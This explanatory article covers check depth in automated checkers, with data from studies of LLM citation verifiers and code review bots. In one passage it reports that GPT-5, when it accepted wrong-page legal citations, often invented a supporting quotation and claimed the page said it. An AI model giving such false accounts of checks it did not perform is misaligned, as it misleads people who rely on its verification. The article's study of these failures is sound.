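# How deep an automated checker must look to catch near-miss errors

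## What makes a check deep or shallow?

An automated checker is a program that examines a piece of work and either passes it or flags a problem. Citation checkers compare a document's references with the sources they point to, code review bots read proposed changes to software, and proof assistants verify mathematical proofs step by step. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also grade answers, essays and code, and in this role they are called LLM judges. Organisations use automated checkers when they have more work to check than people can read closely.

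A checker can work correctly and still miss an error that its check does not cover. A near-miss error is an error in otherwise correct work, so the work passes any check that does not examine the faulty detail. Examples are a citation to the wrong page of the right book, a bug that appears only in combination with another file, and a valid proof of a theorem slightly different from the intended one. Such an error may be obvious to anyone who looks at the faulty detail.

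*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of doing mathematics with an AI system, describes near-miss errors from the user's side. A subtly wrong step looks exactly like a right one. If nobody checks it, the mistake spreads into all later work, and the contradiction appears far from its cause.

### One sentence, five checks

In an invented example, a report on a heart drug says "The trial cut deaths by 12%" and cites Table 3 of a published paper. The paper exists and describes the trial, but the 12% in Table 3 is the fall in hospital admissions. A checker can run five checks on the sentence, each going further into the source.

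| Check | What the checker has to open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | A library catalogue | Pass |
| Do the authors and the year match? | The paper's catalogue record | Pass |
| Does the topic fit? | The abstract | Pass |
| Does Table 3 contain "12%"? | The full text, at Table 3 | Pass |
| Does the 12% concern deaths? | The row and column labels of Table 3 | Fail |

The four checks that pass are still worth running, because each would catch another kind of mistake: a made-up reference, a garbled one, a real paper about something else, or a mistyped figure. But they give the same results for this sentence as for the correct one, "The trial cut hospital admissions by 12%", so they can't distinguish the two, and repeating them wouldn't help.

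Real citation errors can be ranked by depth in a similar way. In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) distinguishes citations to cases that do not exist, citations that combine one case's name with another's volume reference, quotations that do not appear in the cited case, and references to a page that does not support the point. The closest real counterpart of the 12% example is a wrong page in the right case, which Verma (2026) also studies in *Is this Citation on Point?*

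A check is deep enough only for a stated kind of error, because checking has no natural stopping point. Suppose the author had written "hospital admissions". The sentence would pass a version of all five checks and could still mislead. If admissions fell from 25% of patients to 22%, the fall is 12% of the original figure but only 3 percentage points, and a reader might take it for 12 points. The 12% might apply only to patients under 65, with that limit given in a footnote. The journal might have retracted the paper, in which case the evidence is in a notice outside the paper.

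A deeper check does not replace the shallower ones. A checker that goes straight to a stored copy of Table 3 can catch a wrong outcome but miss a wrong year in the reference.

### The parts of check depth

Check depth is how far a check goes, in three respects: the unit it judges, the evidence it opens and the effort it spends.

The unit of checking is the piece of work that receives one verdict, such as a whole report, a paragraph, a sentence, a claim or a single figure. Smaller units make it easier to locate an error, but they don't always make the check deeper. The search for "12%" checks only the figure, which passes because it is in the table. The word "deaths" would also pass on its own if the trial counted deaths. The mistake is in connecting the two, so a check can catch it only if the unit includes both.

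Evidence is whatever the checker consults besides the unit itself. For the 12% sentence, it could be nothing, the catalogue record, the abstract, the full paper, or the trial's raw data. Evidence sets a hard limit on the other two parts. For example, a checker that never opens Table 3 cannot establish what the 12% refers to unless the abstract repeats the result or the checker is an LLM whose training data included the paper.

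Effort is the amount of work a checker does on a given unit with given evidence. It depends on how closely the checker reads, how many passes it makes and how large a model it uses. A text search is enough to find "12%" in Table 3. To find out what the 12% measures, the checker has to match the cell to its row label and the label to the noun in the sentence. That can take some work if, for instance, the row label is "primary endpoint" and the endpoint is defined six pages earlier.

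The three can vary separately. Suppose a checker judges every sentence of the report but opens no sources. It can only assess whether the 12% sentence is plausible and fits the rest of the text, and a 12% cut in deaths is a plausible result for a heart drug. More effort would not help much, since repeating the check a hundred times would still only test plausibility. Now suppose a checker opens every source but gives one verdict on the whole report. If the report has 200 cited sentences and one is wrong, "well supported" is a fair verdict, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake.

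*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes checkers that use small units but no outside sources. These methods split an LLM's answer into sentences or claims and compare each one with other answers from the same model to the same question. The paper separates three design decisions: how to split the text, how to score each unit against the evidence, and how to combine the scores. Combining the scores can hide an error that splitting exposed. If 199 sentences score 1 and the wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.995, while the minimum is 0.

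For step-by-step reasoning, *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the size of the unit and "contextual scope" as separate dimensions. Contextual scope is how much of the earlier, already verified argument the checker receives along with the unit. It is narrower than evidence as used here, because it excludes outside sources. The paper describes drawbacks to both a narrow and a wide scope. Giving the checker only the premises a step needs reduces distraction, but a person or program has to pick out those premises and can pick wrongly. Giving it everything verified so far is safer but includes irrelevant material.

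Computer security has long divided checking effort into parts. Common Criteria (2012), an edition of an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, lists three ways to put more effort into an evaluation: including more of the product (scope), examining finer details of its design (depth), and working in a more structured and formal manner (rigour). Its stated goal is to use the least effort that provides the necessary assurance. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *depth* more broadly, to include both rigour and level of detail, with levels running from basic through focused to comprehensive. Check depth is broader than either definition, mainly because it also includes which evidence the checker opens. *Grading the Graders* (2026) focuses mainly on the choice of evidence, ranking checkers of LLM reasoning on six levels according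 to where their ground truth comes from and what a verdict guarantees.

### Three uses of "verification granularity"

Research on LLM checkers often uses the phrase "verification granularity", and it has at least three meanings.

For Fang and colleagues, the depth of a check depends on the size of the unit it judges. Units range from a single arithmetic operation to a full paragraph that explains one stage of a solution.

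*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines verification granularity as the number of writing steps between calls to the verifier. When the system calls the verifier after every step, the verifier scores partial answers and the system drops the weak ones early. If the interval is as long as the answer, the verifier sees only finished answers, and the system picks the best.

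In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use "score granularity" to mean the number of levels on the grading scale. They point out that adding more levels gives the verifier no new information about the work. It only lets the model express its existing belief with less rounding.

A system can be fine-grained in one sense and coarse in the others. Suppose an LLM writes a report in ten sections. Unit size is whether the checker judges sections or sentences, frequency is whether it runs after each section or once at the end, and scale is whether it marks out of 5 or out of 20. Frequency and scale both affect how well a checker performs, but neither makes it read Table 3. A checker that has not read the table might give the 12% sentence 17 out of 20 instead of 4 out of 5, and the sentence passes either way. "Unit of checking" is the safer term for unit size.

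### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Measuring a checker takes a set of items for which someone already knows the right verdict. Suppose the set is 1,000 sentences with citations, of which 50 contain an error. The checker looks up each reference in a catalogue and compares the authors and year, and does nothing more. These are invented counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
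| Sentences with an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct sentences | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All sentences | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the table, and Google gives the standard formulas on its pages for developers.

Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity.

The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the check flags. In this example it is 38 out of 950, or 4%, and the false alarms are correct references to papers that the catalogue doesn't hold.

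Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, which here is 40 out of 78, or about 51%. Someone who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about half the time.

A "positive" here is a flag, but some papers use the word the opposite way. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), which examines programs that mark the answers of models in training, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the program accepts. In the table above, that would be a missed error.

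Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when errors are rare. The checker in the table gives 952 correct verdicts out of 1,000, or 95.2%, but a program that passed every item without checking it would score 95%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are, even if the checker stays the same. Write *p* for the share of items that contain an error, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

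precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With *p* at 5%, as in the table, precision is 51%. If only 1% of the sentences contain an error, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of about 17%, which means about one flag in six is a real error. For this reason *HALLMARK* (2026), a paper on when to deploy LLM citation verifiers, recalculates their precision at the low rate of invented references that a real publication venue might see.

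### Easy and hard errors in one figure

Of the 50 errors in the example, 40 are references to papers that do not exist and 10 are near-miss errors like the 12% sentence. The catalogue lookup flags all of the first kind and none of the second, so its overall recall of 80% mostly reflects how many errors of each kind were in the set, rather than how well it catches errors in general.

If writers invent fewer references but keep misreading tables, the next test set might contain 10 invented papers and 40 near misses. The same checker's recall would then fall to 20%, making it look worse because the writers had improved. Conversely, adding obvious errors to a test set raises recall without improving the checker.

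Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical pregnancy test. The test would seem to perform better at an antenatal clinic, where most visitors are either definitely pregnant or very unlikely to be, than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem called hidden stratification, in which the data contain distinct subsets that nobody has recognised. A large subset can then dominate the overall figure and hide poor performance on a small one.

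In *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) argue that the true characteristic of a test is its threshold of detectability, meaning how marked the disease has to be before the test picks it up, and that any sensitivity figure only reflects how many patients in one group lie above that threshold. Much the same is true of automated checkers. *Where the Verifier Fails* traces one case to a marking program that tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It rejects 101 when the right answer is 100, but accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. The share of off-by-one errors it catches depends on how many large answers the test includes, whereas the tolerance predicts its behaviour on any set of answers.

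The analogy is imperfect because citation errors do not lie on one scale from faint to marked, but it still makes sense to report recall separately for each kind of error, along with the number of errors of that kind. The number matters because, with only ten near misses in the set, catching one more changes their recall by ten percentage points.

Separate figures also let readers compare recall on near misses with the false positive rate, which the pooled figure does not. A checker that never examines the detail that is wrong can't distinguish near misses from correct work, so it will flag both at about the same rate. In the example, that is 4% of the time, or less than one flag in ten near misses. Making the checker flag work more readily would raise its recall on near misses, but would raise the false positive rate by about as much. Recall on near misses is evidence that the checker examines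 the detail at all only if it is clearly higher than the false positive rate.

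## Why does a citation checker pass a real source that does not support the claim?

The two main reasons are that the checker may never read the passage that would show whether the source supports the claim, and that it may read that passage but accept it because it is about the right subject.

Verma gives an example from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, a 2003 decision of a federal court in New York, as "217 F.R.D. 309, 322", and quoted the opinion as calling a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable". This citation means that the opinion starts on page 309 of volume 217 of a series of law reports, and that the support is on page 322, the pinpoint page. The case exists, the reference is accurate, and the Zubulake rulings discuss principles of this kind, but the quoted words are not in the opinion.

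A checker can ask five questions about such a reference:

1. Does the case exist?
2. Do the name, volume, page, court and year belong to the same case?
3. Is the opinion about the right subject?
4. Does the opinion support the statement?
5. Does page 322 support it?

A checker can answer questions 1 and 2 from a catalogue and can usually answer question 3 from a summary, but it needs the text itself for questions 4 and 5. The Zubulake citation fails on question 4, while a citation to the wrong page of the right opinion fails only on question 5.

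### Checkers that never read the source

Some tools stop at level 2 by design. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe one for scientific papers. It extracts the title, authors, identifier, venue and year from each reference, looks for the work on the web and in scholarly databases, and compares the fields. The result is a product:

*S* = *c*(title) × *c*(authors) × *c*(identifier) × *c*(venue) × *c*(year)

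Each *c* is 1 if the field agrees with the record and 0 if it doesn't, so a single mismatch marks the reference as fake. The formula does not include the sentence that cites the paper, so the tool would pass the 12% heart-drug sentence from the previous section, however large a model it used.

The matching rules are strict about titles, but they must also allow for variant forms of authors' names and for the change of venue and year when a preprint becomes a journal article. So a reference with a slightly wrong year could pass the check.

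Checkers still miss some errors even at level 2. Shi and colleagues assembled 9,442 references, of which 2,967 were wrong. They found 467 of these in real manuscripts and created the other 2,500 by altering titles, authors and other fields. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of each group. Shi and colleagues take the equal rates as evidence that the artificial errors behave like real ones, but this is weak evidence, since a detector can catch the same share of two quite different mixtures of errors.

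Lookups can also flag correct citations as errors when the catalogue has gaps. The test set in *Who Checks the Citations?* includes 132 correct legal citations for which CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, returned no match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged about 11%, because it often searched for the opinion by its content instead. This avoids false alarms but doesn't check the reference number.

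### How often real sources fail to support claims

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, measured what a checker would miss if it only confirmed that sources exist. Three AI agents with access to biomedical databases answered open research questions, and their answers contained 4,863 citations with identifiers, such as PubMed numbers. About 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) did not exist. An LLM judge then compared each real record with the claim it was cited for and rated 15.9% as not supporting it.

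In one case, an agent wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a PubMed ID. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial in its text, but the ID belonged to an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine.

The 15.9% failure rate depends heavily on the judge. A second LLM judge, from a different developer, rated 10.6% of the citations as failures. People without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the LLM judges and agreed with them only moderately. Jeong treats the figure as provisional until experts have checked it. It also counts only outright failures. The main judge rated another 46.7% of the citations as partial support, and 10 of 25 partial cases became failures under a stricter reading.

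Both judges read only titles and abstracts, which puts the audit between levels 3 and 4. They can reject a good citation because the supporting result appears only in the full paper, or pass a bad one because the abstract agrees with the claim but a later table does not. A re-check of 149 citations against the full text gave a rate of 16.1%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 23%.

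A checker can also miss a wrong paper when it grades the answer as a whole, because one good citation can be enough for the answer to pass. Each answer received a mark for whether it backed its claims with real evidence, and that mark had no detectable connection with whether the answer contained a wrong paper. Of the answers that passed on evidence despite containing a wrong paper, 73% also contained a citation that did support its claim.

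Human authors make these errors too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of medical journals that put the share of references misrepresenting their source at 25.4%, and the share with major errors at 11.9%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%, partly because the studies differed in what they counted.

Liu and colleagues sort such errors into nine categories:

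- a wrong number
- a reversed finding
- a wrong name or other detail
- a garbled technical term
- a claim broader than the source
- a claim narrower than the source
- a claim that the source supports only in part
- a claim that it does not support at all
- anything else

They found published examples of every category except the last. One article reported a 32% loss of patients before treatment, but the passage it cited gives an average of 23%. Another said a protein had not been observed in the gut of certain mice, while its source reports the protein there, most abundantly in the colon.

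In a subtler case, a research team counted how many focus groups studies used. The team recommended no number, but another article cited their paper as recommending three. The team later examined 205 articles that cited the paper and found that 50.7% had presented its description as advice. A checker that looks for the right topic, or even the right numbers, could easily pass those citations.

These examples show that each kind of error occurs, but not how common it is. Annotators produced most of the errors in the dataset of 1,453 citations by distorting correct citations, so the proportion of each kind reflects how they built the dataset.

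### The right case at the wrong page

Verma tested level 5 directly, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file. The experiment kept only citations that offer a case as direct support for a legal statement, leaving out those that give background or trace a case's history. It then introduced three kinds of seeded error:

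- an unrelated case in place of the cited one
- another case cited earlier in the same document (court opinions only)
- a different page of the same case

The model received the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or the whole cited document if the citation gave no page. The task was to determine whether the citation supported the statement and give a reason. Because the source was provided, failure to find it cannot explain a wrong verdict.

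The test covered thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.4 ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made fourteen configurations. The table gives results for six of them, in percent. "False alarms" is the false positive rate.

| Model | Unrelated case (opinions) | Case from same document (opinions) | Wrong page (opinions) | False alarms (opinions) | Wrong page (briefs) | False alarms (briefs) |
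|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

Across all fourteen configurations, recall was 93% to 100% for an unrelated case and 74% to 93% for another case from the same document. For a wrong page, it fell to 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. False positive rates ranged from 4% to 44% in opinions and 5% to 52% in briefs.

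Every configuration flagged wrong pages more often than correct citations, so all of them made some use of the page, but the margin varied a lot. GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in opinions and also flagged about a third of the correct citations. GPT-5 caught slightly fewer wrong pages but raised only a third as many false alarms. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, for example, caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

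It is unclear why recall was higher on briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower statements, so a wrong page stands out more, but did not test this. The figures for briefs also rest on fewer examples, since only 145 of the case citations in that dataset gave a page, compared with 1,074 in the opinions.

Some of the seeded errors may not be real errors, because another page of the same opinion can also support the statement. Three legal analysts each labelled 23 citations from each dataset without seeing the expected answers. On average, their labels matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. True recall may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows, but this much disagreement would not explain why models miss around half of the wrong pages in opinions.

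A larger doubt is whether the seeded errors are realistic. Verma does not claim that they match the mistakes LLMs make when drafting legal documents. An attempt to have an LLM write subtler errors failed because it often changed text unrelated to the citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* did find real page errors in two briefs from before the era of LLM drafting. One cited page 67 of a Supreme Court volume instead of page 68, and the other cited pages 815–16 instead of 809. An error of one page may be harder to catch than a typical seeded one, since neighbouring pages often continue the same argument.

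Verma also ran a small trial of a different kind of near miss, replacing the cited case with one that the cited case discusses, either to criticise it or to explain why it does not apply. Recall was between 68% and 100%, which doesn't support the paper's suggestion that such swaps may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but each set had fewer than 40 examples.

### What the models accept as support

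Verma examined the wrong pages GPT-5 had accepted and concluded that the model was treating a shared topic as support. A wrong page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute, and often the same law. An unrelated case shares much less with the statement, which would explain why models catch it easily.

In one example, a court quoted an earlier opinion for the rule that statements "must be analyzed in context". The correct page was 364, and the seeded error changed it to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a quotation about context that it wrongly said was on the page. In roughly two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5 likewise claimed in its explanation that the page expressly stated something it did not, so a person who read only the explanation would think that the model had checked.

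Many of the test paragraphs quoted the cited opinion word for word. In 92% of the errors GPT-5 missed in these paragraphs, the quoted words were not on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught those errors, but it would also flag harmless differences in spelling or punctuation unless it was built to ignore them.

Topic is probably only part of the explanation, because a model may also rely on law it learned in training. One page that GPT-5 wrongly accepted came from a well-known Supreme Court decision on age discrimination. The model attributed to that page a rule whose correct citation was three pages earlier. It could have recalled the rule from training instead of finding it on the page.

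In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven LLMs the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or absent from it. When the researchers read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, they found that models often accepted statements that were correct as law but missing from the decision.

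One such claim was that an appeal involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision gives only the number of the law that the defendant broke, and that law covers this offence. Demir and Canbaz count accepting the claim as an error because the words are not in the decision. A lawyer might well disagree, since anyone who looked up the law would find the claim correct. The right verdict depends on whether the checker may use evidence from outside the cited source, so whoever designs a test has to decide that beforehand.

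The same experiment suggests that missing support is harder to notice than a contradiction. On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not contain, but only 4.3% of those it contradicted. Much of the gap comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted almost half of the absent claims. Without it, the averages are about 10% and 4%.

A single conflicting sentence is enough to reveal a contradiction, but nothing on page 371 contradicts the rule about context. To reject the citation, a model has to establish that the support is missing from the whole page. This may be part of the reason wrong pages are so difficult.

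Models can also correct an error as they read. Liu and colleagues gave eight LLMs a citing sentence and the relevant passage from the source, and asked them to name the kind of error, if any. In their written reasoning, the models tended to correct a wrong name or a garbled term first and then judge the corrected sentence. This helps when reading a text with typing errors, but it makes a checker miss the errors it is meant to find.

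### More reasoning and stricter instructions

In Verma's experiment, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's recall on wrong pages from 48.5% to 59.8% in opinions and from 64% to 82% in briefs. False alarms fell slightly in both, so the extra reasoning improved the model's judgement rather than just making it flag more citations. It still missed about 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs.

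Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It told the model to confirm that any quoted words were on the page and to decide whether that page, rather than the case in general, supported the exact statement. The model could say that the page "expressly states" something only if the words or a close paraphrase were there. The prompt also included an example of a page that was on topic but wrong.

Recall on wrong pages rose for every configuration, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and by 7 to 36 in briefs. GPT-5 gained 10.5 points in opinions even where the paragraph contained no quotations, so looking for quotations does not explain all of the improvement. False alarms also rose, by 1 to 25 points across the two datasets. In opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from flagging 12% of correct citations to flagging 36%.

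Verma concludes that the prompt makes models flag more citations overall without making them better at telling wrong citations from correct ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms rose by more than its recall, but it seems too pessimistic for some of the others. In opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 with the prompt caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and flagged only 1 point more of the correct citations. A general increase in flagging would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between the two.

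With the prompt and extended reasoning together, GPT-5.4 caught 73% of the wrong pages in opinions and 89% in briefs, but it also flagged about a fifth of the correct citations. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to follow up a false alarm.

### Changing one word or one digit

A small change to the text is not always hard to detect. Demir and Canbaz seeded several kinds of small error and recorded how often the seven models gave exactly the right label:

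| Change to the claim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A condition altered, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| The outcome reversed, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
| A name swapped for another in the same decision | 91% |
| The majority's ruling credited to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | 86% |
| A plausible detail added that the decision does not contain | 81% |
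| An earlier case added that the decision does not cite | 72% |

Changing "affirmed" to "reversed" alters only one word, but it directly contradicts the source. Crediting a ruling to the wrong judge is harder to spot because the ruling does appear in the source, and the model has to keep track of whose opinion it is reading. An added case or detail doesn't contradict anything in the source, so there is no conflict for the checker to detect.

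The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It had extracted the real examples used as patterns for the test claims, so it may have had some advantage. An LLM wrote the claims, and they may be easier or harder than those in real briefs.

Quotations are a stricter test, because replacing a word with a synonym makes a quotation wrong even if its meaning stays the same. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, one deliberate error changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". GPT-5 caught 95% of such changes, Claude Code 72% and a small model, Qwen3-8B, only 31%. These systems had to find the court opinions themselves, so their scores also reflect how well they searched.

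The closest figures come from a test by Liu and colleagues, which reports F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). With extended reasoning, the models scored 0.73 to 0.87 on wrong numbers, but much lower on wrong names and details (0.39 to 0.55), claims that were too broad (0.28 to 0.53) and claims that were too narrow (0.17 to 0.52).

These scores measure whether a model names the right category, so a model with a low score may still have flagged the error. The paper also gives scores of 92% to 97% for separating correct citations from incorrect ones. Those are too high to fit its scores of 0.78 to 0.86 for recognising correct citations, so they don't reliably show how many errors the models would catch.

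A wrong page number often differs from the right one by a single digit. Another of the seeded errors in *Who Checks the Citations?* changes page 514 to page 511. The sentence still looks correct, and a checker can detect the error only by reading page 511.

### When the checker has to find the page itself

Outside experiments, a checker rarely receives the cited page along with the claim. The agents in *Who Checks the Citations?* worked from excerpts of legal briefs and had to look up the cases, using CourtListener and web searches. Access to sources made a large difference: GPT-5 found 84% of all seeded errors with these tools and 58% without them. Recall varied widely by type of error:

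| Seeded error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| One or two quoted words changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The ruling misstated | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Claude Code's flags were correct 76% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5, but it caught almost none of the wrong pages.

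Part of the difficulty is that checkers can't always get the text or page numbers they need. Court opinions are public, but the official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies often leave them out. About 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Without page numbers, a checker can confirm that the opinion supports the statement but not that the cited page does.

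Missing page numbers probably do not explain all of the misses, because about 80% of the retrieved opinions had page numbers. How the agents used their actions also mattered. GPT-5 used 37% of its actions to search inside opinions it had already found, while Qwen3-8B used 15% for this and nearly half to look up references. Finding the case answers only the questions at levels 1 and 2, so an agent that stops there leaves the other three levels unchecked.

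Even GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of the excerpts, and in about half of them it repeated searches it had already made. The typical excerpt contained only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

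## How much code must a review bot read or run to find a bug?

The changed lines alone are enough to find about half of the problems that engineers confirm in code review. Finding the rest requires reading other files, knowing the project or running the program. But current bots miss most bugs because they open the faulty file and don't detect the error.

A code review bot examines a pull request, a proposed change that developers merge into the main code if the reviewers approve it. The bot starts from the diff, a list of the lines that the pull request adds, removes or alters. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its Copilot bot carries out more than one in five code reviews on the site.

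### From the diff to a running program

In an invented example, an online shop stores prices in dollars, and a pull request changes the function `get_price` so that it returns cents. This could cause several bugs, and a review bot would need different evidence to find each one.

| Evidence | A bug that it can expose |
|---|---|
| The diff | The new line multiplies by 10 instead of 100 |
| The rest of the file | A function further down still treats the price as dollars |
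| The whole repository (all the project's files) | The invoice module puts a dollar sign in front of the cents, so a $19.99 item costs $1,999 |
| Knowledge of the project | A partner company's system reads the prices and expects dollars |
| Running the code | 19.99 × 100 comes out as 1998.9999999999998, and the program cuts it to 1998 |

An experienced programmer might suspect the rounding bug from reading the diff, but running the code once would show it. The repository might not mention the partner company at all, so a bot could read every file and still approve that change.

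*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a reviewer needs each level of context. Experienced engineers confirmed 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests and labelled each by the context a reviewer would need to make it. The changed lines were enough for 754 comments (50%), while 518 (34%) needed the whole file and 233 (15%) needed other files or the pull request's description. Language models had proposed 1,114 of the comments, so the set probably underrepresents problems that models seldom notice.

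Five models that saw only the diff, title and description still found between 18% and 43% of the problems labeled as needing the repository, so the labels are also not strict limits. A reviewer can sometimes guess at a problem but would need another file to confirm it.

### A test built from bugs that people confirmed

Many tests of review bots compare the bots' comments with those written by human reviewers. The human comments include trivial remarks and omit bugs the reviewers missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test called CRBugBench from bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed.

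Reviewers found half of the public bugs. The researchers searched popular GitHub projects for review comments that pointed out a problem the author then addressed. They used an LLM to remove comments about style, naming and other matters that were not bugs.

The other half got past review. Here the researchers started from a later pull request that fixed a reported bug and worked backwards:

1. They listed the lines that the fix altered or deleted.
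2. They ran `git blame`, a command that gives the last saved change to touch each line.
3. They picked the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines.

This method, known as SZZ, makes mistakes because it doesn't distinguish a change that merely tidied a line from the one that introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore reviewed 1,168 pairs, each made up of a fix and its suspected cause, and kept 736. Removing those with vague bug reports left 689. SZZ also has trouble with bugs whose fixes only add lines, such as a missing case, because there is no old line to trace. CRBugBench may therefore contain too few errors of omission.

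The researchers checked 40 of the bugs from both sources by hand. They judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the available context, which puts the true share between 80% and 97%.

The finished test has 1,000 public tasks, 500 of each kind, from 98 repositories, and 800 more from two private repositories at a large company. In each task, the bot gets the repository as it stood before the change, and the change with its title and description. It can search the files and run code. It is not told that there is a bug, and it lists its findings, most serious first.

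Three LLM judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide by majority vote whether each finding matches the known bug. The panel agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own marking of 40 reviews (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The main score is the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the first five findings.

CRBugBench has no measure of false alarms. If a bot lists the known bug and four imaginary ones, it gets full marks.

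### What the best bot caught

Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, caught 71.9% of the public bugs within five findings. A review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. The table breaks down these percentages by kind of bug.

| Model | Caught in review: first finding | Caught in review: first five | Got past review: first finding | Got past review: first five |
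|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4 | 59.1 | 27.0 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3 | 79.6 | 36.2 | 64.2 |

Much of the improvement came with longer lists of findings. Opus 4.6 wrote about two findings per review and Opus 5 about six. If only the first finding in each review counts, the average rises from 36% to 42%, a much smaller gain. The extra findings clearly included real bugs, but nobody counted how many of the others were wrong.

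The bugs that got past review are the closest in the test to near-miss errors, because the changes containing them had already gone through the project's own checks. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of them. Human reviewers had caught the other half of the public bugs, so a team that combined its reviewers with Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the total.

Recall was up to 25.5% lower on the private repositories, which are far larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files against about 3,000 for the public ones. A reader could see only 22.8% of their bugs in the diff, compared with 46.1% for the public repositories, but adjusting for this difference explained only 20% of the gap in recall. Unfamiliar business rules and differences in training data could explain some of the rest. The private code was certainly not in the models' training data, whereas the public tasks go back to 2015 and some of the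 later fixes may have been.

### Larger changes and bugs outside the diff

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a task affects the odds of catching the bug while the other features stay the same. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 70% chance means odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. An odds ratio multiplies the odds. If the original chance is *p* and the odds ratio is *r*, then

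new chance = *rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

The odds that a bot catches a bug are 2.621 times as high when the bug is visible in the diff as when finding it takes other evidence. A bot with a 50% chance of catching a bug that needs other evidence would have about a 72% chance of catching a similar one that is visible in the diff.

The odds ratio for diff size is 0.591 per standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. An increase of one standard deviation would lower a 70% chance to about 58%.

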